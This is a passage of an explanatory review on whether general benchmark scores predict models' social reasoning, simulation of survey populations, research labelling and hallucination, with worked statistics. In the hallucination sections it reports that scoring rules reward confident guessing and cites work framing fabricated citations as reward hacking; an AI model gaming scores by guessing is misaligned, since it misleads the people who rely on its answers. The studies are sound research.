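A test's name could be misleading here too. ConfAIde is also a privacy test, but its correlations with the three measures of secret keeping were −0.32, 0.09 and −0.56. They were low because the scoring counted a leak whenever a model named the person with the secret, even in a note explaining how its reply protected that person. When He and colleagues scored only the reply, the correlations rose to 0.37, 0.73 and 0.19.

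The stronger models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, never gave the secret word as a clue, but they said it in the later discussion in 70% and 96% of games respectively. In one game about rugby, the players hinted with words such as "scrum" and "ruck", and then one explained that all the clues pointed to rugby. A caught Chameleon guessed the word in 63% of games in which someone had named it, and in 15% of the others. The instructions did not warn players that the Chameleon could read the discussion, which may explain some of these disclosures, but a person handling confidential calls would be expected to consider that risk without a warning.

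Winning is also an imperfect measure of social skill. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, came first in Insider, a game in which one player secretly knows the word the others are trying to guess. Its team asked such poor questions that the secret player usually had to say the word, which made that player easy to catch.

He and colleagues say their correlations don't establish that the results carry over to dealing with people. Every opponent was another model, and most conversations have no winner. An older study of buying and selling, *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), found a similar pattern among models from 2024. Those with higher scores on MMLU, GPQA and other tests generally got better prices and won more often, but the match was not exact. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo also changed their negotiating style less than other models did when told to play a different character.

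### Predicting a persuaded person and choosing the persuasive reply

Persuasion takes an understanding of the other person and some skill in using it. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) tested both in *PERSO*, using 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to anyone who changes their mind.

In the first task, a model read the opinion and one reply, then chose among four descriptions of what the person would believe, feel or intend next. In the second, it read two replies and rated how persuasive each was. The model was correct if it gave the higher rating to the reply that had changed the person's mind. The second task is closer to judging persuasion than to practising it, because no model tried to persuade anybody.

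Models that were better at predicting beliefs, feelings and intentions were not always better at choosing persuasive replies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best of three DeepSeek models at all three kinds of prediction but the worst at choosing the persuasive reply, with 62% against 69% for the older V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led all models on the three kinds of prediction, while Qwen3.5-397B led on choosing replies, with 76%. Across the 15 sets of results, which include each Qwen model with and without step-by-step reasoning, the rank correlation between predicting beliefs and choosing replies was about 0.5.

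With 200 pairs of replies, each score on the second task has a margin of error of more than six points, so the DeepSeek reversal could be partly luck. Successful replies were also 56% longer on average, which gives a model an easy clue. When Zamani and colleagues removed the pairs that differed most in length, every model scored slightly lower and their ranking stayed much the same.

Zamani and colleagues didn't compare these results with general benchmarks. Model size is a rough substitute for general benchmark scores, and larger Gemma and Qwen models mostly did better on both tasks. Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It raised the largest Qwen model's score on feelings from 41% to 49% but lowered its score on choosing replies from 76% to 73%.

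The comparison with people is too small to be useful. Three computer science students judged 20 pairs of replies, and the best of them scored 75%.

### Replies that people judged

Human readers' judgments are closer to a caller's experience. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 write one character's thoughts and next reply in a given scene. In one scene, two former colleagues meet for coffee. One has raised money for a company, and the other's department is facing cuts. At least three trained annotators compared each pair of replies.

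The annotators criticised the characters' actions more often than their understanding. Models tended to identify the tension in a scene but fail to respond usefully, a fault that a multiple-choice question about the tension would not detect.

Rankings also depended on the situation. Models ranked in a stable order across scenes about friendship, for example, but in a different order in scenes about family, strangers or conflict. The helpline would need results from conversations like its own, because an overall "social" ranking could be as misleading as a general one.

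Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, or nearly unrelated to it, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They point to pairs of models with similar results in science and coding but quite different social rankings, and they give no correlation coefficient. The smallest models, such as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, came at the bottom of the social ranking, as one would predict from general scores.

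*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which tests emotional support, reports that its ranking of models differs markedly from LMArena's. The difference is clear near the top, where LMArena's leading model came fourth and GPT-4.1 rose from ninth to second. But across the 11 models listed, the rank correlation is about 0.7, which is typical for two benchmarks from different categories. LMArena's ranking could therefore help a buyer discard models that are weak at emotional support, but it is less useful for choosing between strong ones.

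That test used a language model to play the person who needed support, a weakness it shares with much of the research on social skills. When Wang and colleagues asked four leading models to judge 152 pairs of replies, the models agreed with the experts' verdict in 43% to 45% of cases, compared with 84% for an individual human annotator. The lowest correlations for secret keeping in the games also came from a model acting as judge, so they deserve less weight than those based on the rules.

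### What each side can claim

These studies suggest that models with very low general scores are usually poor at social tasks too, so a helpline could reasonably use those scores to discard the worst candidates. They also suggest that some transfer extends to unfamiliar families, at least for false beliefs. None of them shows that the best general model will be the best with callers, or that it will be good enough.

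The critics have good reason to object to treating "social ability" as one thing. The ten standard benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed were all closely tied to a single factor, but scores on social tests seem less closely related. *AttuneBench* (2026) separates following someone's emotions, inferring their behaviour, predicting which reply they will prefer and writing the reply, and reports that the rankings of 11 models on these abilities were largely independent. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that models which were good at recognising emotions often failed to stay empathetic during an interaction. A model can therefore have a high average across these skills but be poor at the one a caller needs.

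WinoGrande scores ranked models well on false-belief questions, even though the benchmark contains none. This contradicts the critics' stronger conclusion that a score applies only to the items sampled.

Researchers who insist on testing with real users can object that in most of these studies nobody talked to a model. Interaction may draw on skills that exams don't measure. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) found that scores on tests of emotional intelligence and of reasoning about beliefs correlated better with performance in interactive games than with question-and-answer benchmark scores, though it calls this analysis speculative because good tests of these abilities in language models don't exist yet.

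The most useful missing study would have real callers rate conversations with perhaps twenty recent models that have similar general scores. If those scores still predicted the ratings, a helpline could use them to choose between the leading candidates. At present, a helpline would have to rely on correlations that come mostly from comparing strong models with weak ones it would never consider.

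## Whether general scores predict simulation of people and labelling of social data

Social researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents and to sort large collections of text into categories. Both uses are easier to check than a conversation with a distressed caller, because researchers can compare the model's output with people's actual answers or with labels chosen by human coders. Scores on MMLU-Pro and a test of simulated opinion had a correlation of 0.94, which is stronger than any found in the studies of conversation and games.

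### How SimBench scores a simulated population

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 existing datasets into one benchmark. The questions come from opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambling experiments and joke ratings, answered by people in more than 130 countries. The prompt describes the respondents, for example as people from the United States, and a chat model must estimate what percentage of them chose each option. Slightly more than half of the 13,510 cases cover everyone who answered a question, and the rest cover a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

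The score uses the total variation distance (TVD), the share of predicted answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real answers.

score = 100 × [1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, equal shares)]

"Equal shares" means a prediction that gives every option the same percentage. Suppose that 80% of people would divert a runaway train and 20% would do nothing. Predicting 50% for each puts 30% of the answers in the wrong place. A model that predicts 70% and 30% misplaces only 10% and scores 67. A model that predicts 100% and 0% misplaces 20% and scores 33, even though it identified the majority's choice. (Hu and colleagues average the denominator over a whole dataset, because it would be zero for a question on which people split evenly.)

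Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, and ten models did worse than predicting equal shares for every answer. All 45 models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these scores are out of date. Models were better at predicting stated opinions than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than equal shares on jokes, manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models well behaved also stop the models from imitating people who behave badly.

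### What a correlation of 0.94 is worth

Hu and colleagues found published scores on five general benchmarks for eight of their models. They don't report the intervals below, which follow from their correlations and the number of models.

| Benchmark | Correlation with SimBench | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
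| Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| OTIS AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.48 | −0.34 to 0.88 |

To calculate such an interval, first convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For r = 0.94, z is 1.74. The margin of error is 1.96/√(n − 3), which is 0.88 for eight models, so the 95% interval for z is 0.86 to 2.61. Converting both ends back to correlations gives 0.70 and 0.99.

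Even the lower end of the interval is a strong correlation, so the link with MMLU-Pro is probably real. The order of the benchmarks is much less certain, because the five intervals overlap so much that a different eight models could easily have produced a different order. This weakens Hu and colleagues' conclusion that simulating people depends mainly on broad, knowledge-based reasoning and less on conversational or mathematical skill. Larger models also did better on SimBench, and the correlations don't show whether MMLU-Pro predicts anything that size alone would not.

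The correlation would also shrink if the models were closer in ability, because of range restriction. When r is 0.94, MMLU-Pro accounts for about 88% of the variance in SimBench scores, and other causes account for 12%. Now compare only models whose MMLU-Pro scores vary a third as much. The part that MMLU-Pro accounts for falls to a ninth of its size, from 0.88 to 0.10, because variance is a square. The part due to other causes stays at 0.12, so MMLU-Pro now accounts for less than half of the total. In general,

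r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r′ is the correlation in the narrower group and u is its spread of scores divided by the original spread. With r = 0.94 and u = 1/3, r′ is 0.68. If the true correlation is at the bottom of its interval, 0.70, r′ is only 0.31.

At a correlation of 0.94, the model with the higher MMLU-Pro score in a pair is the better simulator about 89% of the time, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve. At 0.68 this falls to 74%, and at 0.31 to 60%. These percentages also assume that the relationship is a straight line and that models scatter around it equally at every level, which nobody has checked for SimBench. But anyone choosing between models now is likely to see some drop from 89%, because the leading models have such similar MMLU-Pro scores.

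Two other SimBench results suggest that simulation and exam performance do not always improve together. Step-by-step reasoning usually helps with mathematics and logic, but it raised o4-mini's SimBench score by only about one point and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by about the same amount. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but it made predictions worse on the questions that divided people most. A model's average SimBench score could therefore mislead a pollster studying a divisive issue, and its average exam score could be even more misleading.

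### Canadian and Pakistani opinion

An average over 130 countries can also hide large differences between them. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 35 base models, mostly released between 2022 and 2024. Base models are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results on MMLU, GPQA and about a dozen other general benchmarks to one number, which captured 62% of the variation in those results. They then examined how well this number predicted each model's error in reproducing World Values Survey answers from 17 countries and territories.

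General scores explained 60% of the variation in models' error for Canada, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77. They explained 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan, where the correlation was about 0.25. They would therefore have helped a pollster choose a model to simulate Canadians, but would have been almost useless for choosing one to simulate Pakistanis.

Ziems and colleagues link this difference to how often each place appears in models' training text. In a sample of web text containing a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), they counted the names of ten large cities per region. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and Burmese cities 761 times. The more often a region's cities appeared, the better general scores tended to predict how well models simulated its people, with a rank correlation of 0.8. A plausible reason is that more capable models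 learn more from their training text, which helps only if that text contains enough information about the place.

How often city names appear can't be the whole explanation. The published counts cover only eight regions, so the true rank correlation could be as low as about 0.2. Pakistan's cities also appeared nearly five times as often as Myanmar's, yet general scores predicted Pakistani opinion slightly less well. The sample comes from one public collection of web text, while the 35 models were trained on many different ones.

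In a second experiment in the same study, Ziems and colleagues tested 85 small models that shared a design and a source of training text but differed in how much computation went into training them. Among these models, more computation meant less error even for Myanmar, where it explained about 90% of the variation. General scores may fail to predict this error across developers because some developers' training text covers Myanmar better than others', which an exam like MMLU hardly measures.

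The results for individual behaviour varied just as widely. In Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments, a model sees a participant's earlier choices and predicts the next one. Across 22 experiments, models' general scores typically explained about a quarter of the variation in their prediction error. They explained 72% in an experiment where people chose products using reviews of differing reliability.

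For an experiment on how people with amnesia learn categories, Ziems and colleagues report no relationship, although their table shows 6% of the variation explained. The significance levels in that table are consistent with about 20 models, not 35. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

A lack of relevant training doesn't seem to fully explain weak results on some experiments. Ziems and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101, then examined five experiments where scale had helped least. On four of them, the largest models still had no significant advantage over the smallest. These included choices between risky gambles and a game in which the rewards for different options were related.

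### A forecasting result that does not add up

The study's third task uses a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1986. The model receives a person's earlier answers and predicts their answers in 2019. Ziems and colleagues report that the general score explains 60% of the variation here too, which would make it a good guide to how well a model forecasts people's lives.

The correlations for the separate benchmarks are much weaker. The strongest is 0.43, for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The correlation is 0.36 for MMLU-Pro and only 0.04 for a test of multi-step reasoning. The study reports these values as negative because better models make smaller errors. A composite can predict better than any of its parts, but only by a limited amount.

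The correlation between a first principal component and an outcome is

Σwᵢrᵢ / √λ

where wᵢ is the weight of each benchmark, rᵢ is that benchmark's correlation with the outcome, and λ is the variance of the component. With k benchmarks, a component that carries 62% of the variation has λ = 0.62k. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the weights themselves can add up to √k at most. Even if every benchmark correlated with the outcome at 0.43, the composite could therefore reach only 0.43/√0.62, or about 0.55. That is 30% of the variation, half of what the study reports, and the low correlations of some benchmarks push the real limit lower still.

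The Canadian result passes the same check, since its strongest single benchmark correlates at 0.78 and the composite at 0.77. For the forecasting task, the two sets of figures probably come from different models or scores, or one of them is wrong. Unless someone explains the difference, it is safer to assume that general scores predict this kind of forecasting only moderately at best. Progress also looks slow, since Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising the best accuracy from 65% to 70% would take over a thousand times more computation.

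### Individuals, groups and customers

Some studies find no consistent link between general ability and accuracy in simulating people. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on predicting party preference, attitudes to immigration, religious views and reactions to a company scandal. When the models had no information about the respondents, neither size nor general ability consistently predicted how well the models' answers matched the population's. Across four Qwen3 models with 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters, the error on religion fell with each increase in size, from 0.54 to 0.26 overall, while the error on immigration rose from 0.30 to 0.48.

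Wang and colleagues' results may differ from SimBench's partly because the two studies collected answers differently. Wang and colleagues collected one answer at a time, whereas chat models in SimBench give percentages, and Hu and colleagues found that chat models do much better when they give percentages. Wang and colleagues' study also covers only four topics, so one unusual topic can strongly affect its results.

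When Wang and colleagues added details about each respondent, larger models generally became better at predicting individuals. But better individual predictions sometimes came with a worse match to the group's overall split of answers, as can happen when a model gives everyone the most likely answer. A campaign predicting one voter's reaction may therefore need a different model from a pollster estimating the national split.

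Many researchers care less about either of these than about how attitudes go together, such as whether anxious people are also less trusting. Lee (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models real people's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them answer another. Across 139 pairs of questionnaires, the simulated relationships correlated with the human ones at 0.70 to 0.73, mainly because they had the right sign rather than the right size. The three model families did almost equally well. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that simulated respondents get the direction of such relationships right but are too consistent and too similar to one another. A study based on them could therefore overstate how strongly two attitudes are connected.

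Simulating a person in conversation is harder still. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with 451 people, all playing airline and retail customers across 165 tasks. On a similarity index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, outcomes and feedback, different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

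The simulated customers cooperated too readily and gave all their details at the start, so the customer-service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial had a similar fault. A company that tested its service on simulated customers like these would probably overestimate how well it works, and choosing the simulator with the highest general score might not prevent this.

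### How labelling errors change research conclusions

Labelling is more common than simulation in published research. An early evaluation by Ziems and others in 2024 covered a range of social-science tasks. According to *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (2026), it and similar studies found that results varied substantially between tasks, and warned that fluent answers don't prove expert knowledge or valid measurement. Those results are now dated, but the warning about measurement led to the more useful question of whether a researcher who relies on a model's labels will reach the right conclusion.

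Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested this with 37 labelling tasks from published studies. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a false conclusion because of how someone set up the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

1. Take texts that people have already labelled, such as sentences from British party manifestos marked as economically left-wing or right-wing.
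2. State a hypothesis, for example that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones.
3. Use the human labels to test whether the difference is statistically significant.
4. Replace the human labels with a model's and repeat the test.
5. Count an error if the model's labels produce a difference that the human labels do not, miss one that they do, or reverse its direction.

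They did this for 2,361 hypotheses with 18 models and several prompts per task.

| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
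| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |

The overall risk weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally, so it is half the sum of the other three columns. Labels from the smallest Llama model were barely more useful than random ones. GPT-4o's were clearly better but still led to the wrong conclusion almost a third of the time.

General scores predicted this risk. Models that scored above 50% on MMLU-Pro had an average risk of about 30%, compared with nearly 50% for models that scored below 20%. The pattern held across model families, which supports the view that general ability helps on specialised tasks. Among the seven strongest models, however, the risk ranged only from 31% to 35%, and the newer Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen2.5-32B. As with social reasoning, MMLU-Pro was more useful for rejecting weak models than for choosing among strong ones.

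The risk of error depended far more on the task than on the model. It was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on political ideology. In a statistical analysis of what made errors more likely, differences between tasks accounted for 21% of the explained variation and differences between models for 2.5%, though most of the variation remained unexplained.

High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. In one task, labels with an accuracy score (F1) of 93% led to the wrong conclusion half the time. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Conservative sentences and 100 of 1,000 Labour sentences are about immigration. A model labels every sentence correctly except 50 Conservative ones, which it wrongly labels as being about immigration. It gets 97.5% of the sentences right, but its labels put immigration at 15% of Conservative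 sentences and 10% of Labour ones, a difference that is highly statistically significant but doesn't exist.

Models do make errors that lean in one direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six tasks and found that some avoided harmful labels while others applied them too often. All three labelled strong political stances as closer to neutral than they were. If one party's supporters write more bluntly than the other's, errors like these could hide or exaggerate the difference between the two groups. A general benchmark score would not show this, because it measures how many errors a model makes and not which way they lean.

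The freedom to choose among models and prompts also makes deliberate misuse easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven strongest models, the figure was still about 70%.

### Whether the human labels deserve so much trust

Baumann and colleagues use a strict test. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, they count it as an error, although the two results are almost the same. Errors were most common near the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A second team of human coders would also have reached different conclusions in some cases, and the study doesn't measure how often. The researchers left out texts on which the human coders had disagreed, so the remaining labels should be fairly reliable, but this also removed the cases with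 no clear right answer.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) looked at those disagreements directly. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts from each. Thirteen models, three doctoral students and 165 online workers labelled the texts with the same instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The models included small open ones as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so general ability seems to have made little difference beyond a fairly low level.

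Models also tended to disagree on the texts that divided the students, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement in both groups. This suggests that some apparent model errors come from vague definitions, so better instructions may help a researcher more than a higher-scoring model.

The students were the three authors. They are not specialists in all 14 subjects, and they relied on instructions pieced together from the published articles. The results are compatible with those of Baumann and colleagues, because a model can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still make errors that favour one side of a comparison.

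### What social scientists check

Researchers who use model labels could find such problems by comparing a sample of them with careful human labels. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed how often researchers do this. They searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025, and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks, of which 47 involved labelling and three involved simulating survey respondents.

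For eight of the 50 tasks, the papers reported no validation. For 28 of the other 42, they reported only one kind of validation, usually a comparison with labels from people or another program. Few papers checked whether the labels predicted an outcome they should be related to, or whether the labels measured a similar concept instead. For 29 tasks, the researchers didn't define the concept beyond a word or short phrase. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was offensive without saying what counted as offensive.

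The 27 papers are early, and practice may improve as journals set rules. But they appeared in journals whose practices other researchers copy, and most of the papers used the labels in their main analysis. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that no single benchmark can replace this checking, because social scientists use models for so many purposes and even closely related tasks may need different measures of success.

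The number of human-labelled posts used to check a model also matters. Desai and colleagues found human labels for as few as 50 posts out of 68,000. If a model labels 45 of 50 correctly, its true accuracy could be from about 79% to 96%. And if one post in fifty is hate speech, a random sample of 50 will contain one example on average, too few to show whether the model can recognise it.

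## Whether hallucination scores carry over from one domain to another

A researcher can find a model's wrong labels by comparing a sample with human ones, but a tenant who asks a chatbot how long they have to contest an eviction usually has nothing to compare the answer with. If the model can't determine the deadline, its response should make that clear. A made-up deadline would be a hallucination, which is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given.

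Exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro don't measure hallucination, because a model scores zero on a question whether it admits ignorance or makes up a wrong answer. Developers therefore also publish hallucination scores, and a legal-aid clinic might hope that a model with a good score will also avoid making things up about the law.

### What the tests count as a hallucination

Some tests check whether a model can recall facts without looking anything up. SimpleQA, from OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions, one of which asks when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. One sample question asks which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. An agent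 running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

Faithfulness tests give a model a text and check whether the text supports its answer. In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, a model answers a request using a long document, and other models judge whether the document supports the answer. Summarisation tests check summaries in the same way. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, describes an older method, ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE can miss serious errors. If the reference reads "The court did not uphold the camping ban" and a model leaves out "not", the summary still matches seven of the eight words. Newer methods such as FActScore split an answer into single facts and check each one, as *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*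 (2026) explains.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) uses 817 questions that invite popular false answers to test whether models repeat misconceptions they may have learned from human writing. The best model in the original study, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to be less truthful.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give an example from Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool. Asked about abortion law, it relied on a real case that described the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The answer was wrong about the law, but a faithfulness test might have passed it because it followed its source. None of the three kinds of test counts omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the first NOHARM study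 of medical advice.

### How the scoring rule can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 70 right. Model B declines 40 and gets 55 of the other 60 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 55 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 70% | 55% |
| Right minus wrong | 40 | 50 |
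| Right answers out of answers given | 70% | 92% |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B scores higher if each wrong answer cancels a right one. If a wrong answer loses L points, A scores 70 − 30L and B scores 55 − 5L, so they tie at L = 0.6. A is the better choice for a pub quiz, where wrong answers carry no penalty, but a clinic would probably choose B because a tenant given a false deadline can lose their home.

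AA-Omniscience's main score, the Omniscience Index, sets L at 1:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number that are right but not at the required level of detail, and a the number of questions the model declined. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the study.

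Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. It is 100% for Model A and 11% for Model B. People easily misread it as the share of all answers that are wrong. Live in the Future, a website, gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model therefore answered 86% of the remaining 43% of questions wrongly, which is about 37% of all questions, or 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. The website instead divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one.

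A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model's answers are more often right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 81%. Per 100 questions, Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones, while GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong and 39 right. Haiku withheld answers more often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable. Leaving out partly correct answers, 42% of Haiku's were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's.

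### The argument that tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary benchmarks help hallucination persist. They published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026.

Their argument begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the rate of false statements that such a model produces:

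false statements ≥ 2m − v/f − δ

Here m is the model's error rate when it judges whether statements are valid, given a set in which half are valid and half are false. The ratio v/f is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible false ones, and it is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For a model that can't tell real birthdays from false ones, m is 0.5, so nearly every birthday it states will be false. The paper also shows, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

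Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but accuracy scoring rewards guessing instead. If a model has probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and declining earns none, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, which favour the versions that guess.

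They propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points, so a guess with probability q of being right earns q − 3(1 − q) points on average. This is positive only when q is above 0.75, so a model that follows the rule answers only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA but made far more errors, getting more than three quarters of the questions wrong. They also tested a simple precaution on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models,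 so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a weak objection to the point about scoring. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and declining, because it only computes the next word, so rewards change the style of what it writes but it will go on producing falsehoods. But "I don't know" is also a series of words, and training can make it more or less likely, as the difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini suggests.

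A more serious problem is that the argument doesn't show how much hallucination the incentive causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Accuracy scoring clearly rewards guessing, but it is less clear how far guessing would fall if the leaderboards changed.

Changing the scores may also have a serious drawback. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), even a model with well-calibrated confidence might have to decline a prohibitive number of questions before its remaining answers became highly reliable. The paper adds that many claimed reductions in hallucination come from models declining more often, without getting any better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. Model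 B, for example, may have no more knowledge than Model A, since its results would have matched A's exactly if it had guessed on the 40 questions it declined and got 15 right.

Stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that training with a fixed penalty gives a model a fixed tolerance for risk, but a quiz player and a law clinic need different tolerances. In an earlier attempt to train a model to follow thresholds in the prompt, the model behaved the same way at different thresholds. Existing models can adapt somewhat, though, since GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini once the prompts explained the scoring.

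### Whether hallucination tests measure more than general ability

If guessing and knowledge both affect a hallucination score, the test could mainly measure knowledge. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) found that this was largely true of TruthfulQA. They used principal component analysis to combine twelve ability benchmarks, including MMLU and MedQA, into one score for each of 26 chat models. Results on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version had a rank correlation of 0.81 with this score and a correlation of 0.83 with the amount of computation used in training.

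Ren and colleagues compare the 0.81 correlation with an average of 0.675 between pairs of ability benchmarks. This comparison exaggerates how closely TruthfulQA is tied to ability relative to the ability benchmarks, because the 0.81 is a correlation with a combined score and the 0.675 is an average between single tests. The combined score captured 70.8% of the variation in the twelve benchmarks, so a typical benchmark would correlate with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. TruthfulQA therefore behaved much like another ability benchmark, and a clinic that already knew a model's general score would have learned little from it.

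The result seems to contradict the original 2021 study, which found that larger models were less truthful. But that study had people judge written answers from older models, while Ren and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and mostly newer models. Their correlation was lower for base models, at about 0.70.

TruthfulQA has other weaknesses. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that the benchmark's true answers tend to be longer and more hedged than its false ones, so a simple classifier could partly separate them by style. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date. The style clues seem to have little effect on how models rank. When *Judging by the Cover* (2026) removed the questions with the clearest clues, leaving 476 of 790, the new ranking of 14 models correlated at 0.915 with the old one. Random sets of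 476 questions gave an average correlation of 0.961, so some of the small change could be due to chance.

Tests of factual recall agree well with each other but not with TruthfulQA. *SSP-Bench* (2026) tested 20 models on newly generated factual questions, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with SimpleQA and 0.80 with TriviaQA, an older quiz. With TruthfulQA, Kendall's τ was only 0.29, which corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.4 and could be due to chance. However, the models declined only 2.28% of the questions on average, so the test could barely measure whether they declined the questions they would have got wrong, and its hallucination ranking was almost the same as its accuracy ranking.

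Spotting other people's false statements also seems to depend on knowledge. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared how accurately 14 models described people and things in Chinese with how well they located errors in Chinese text. The correlation was 0.83 (95% interval about 0.54 to 0.95). The paper suggests both tasks draw on the same memory of facts.
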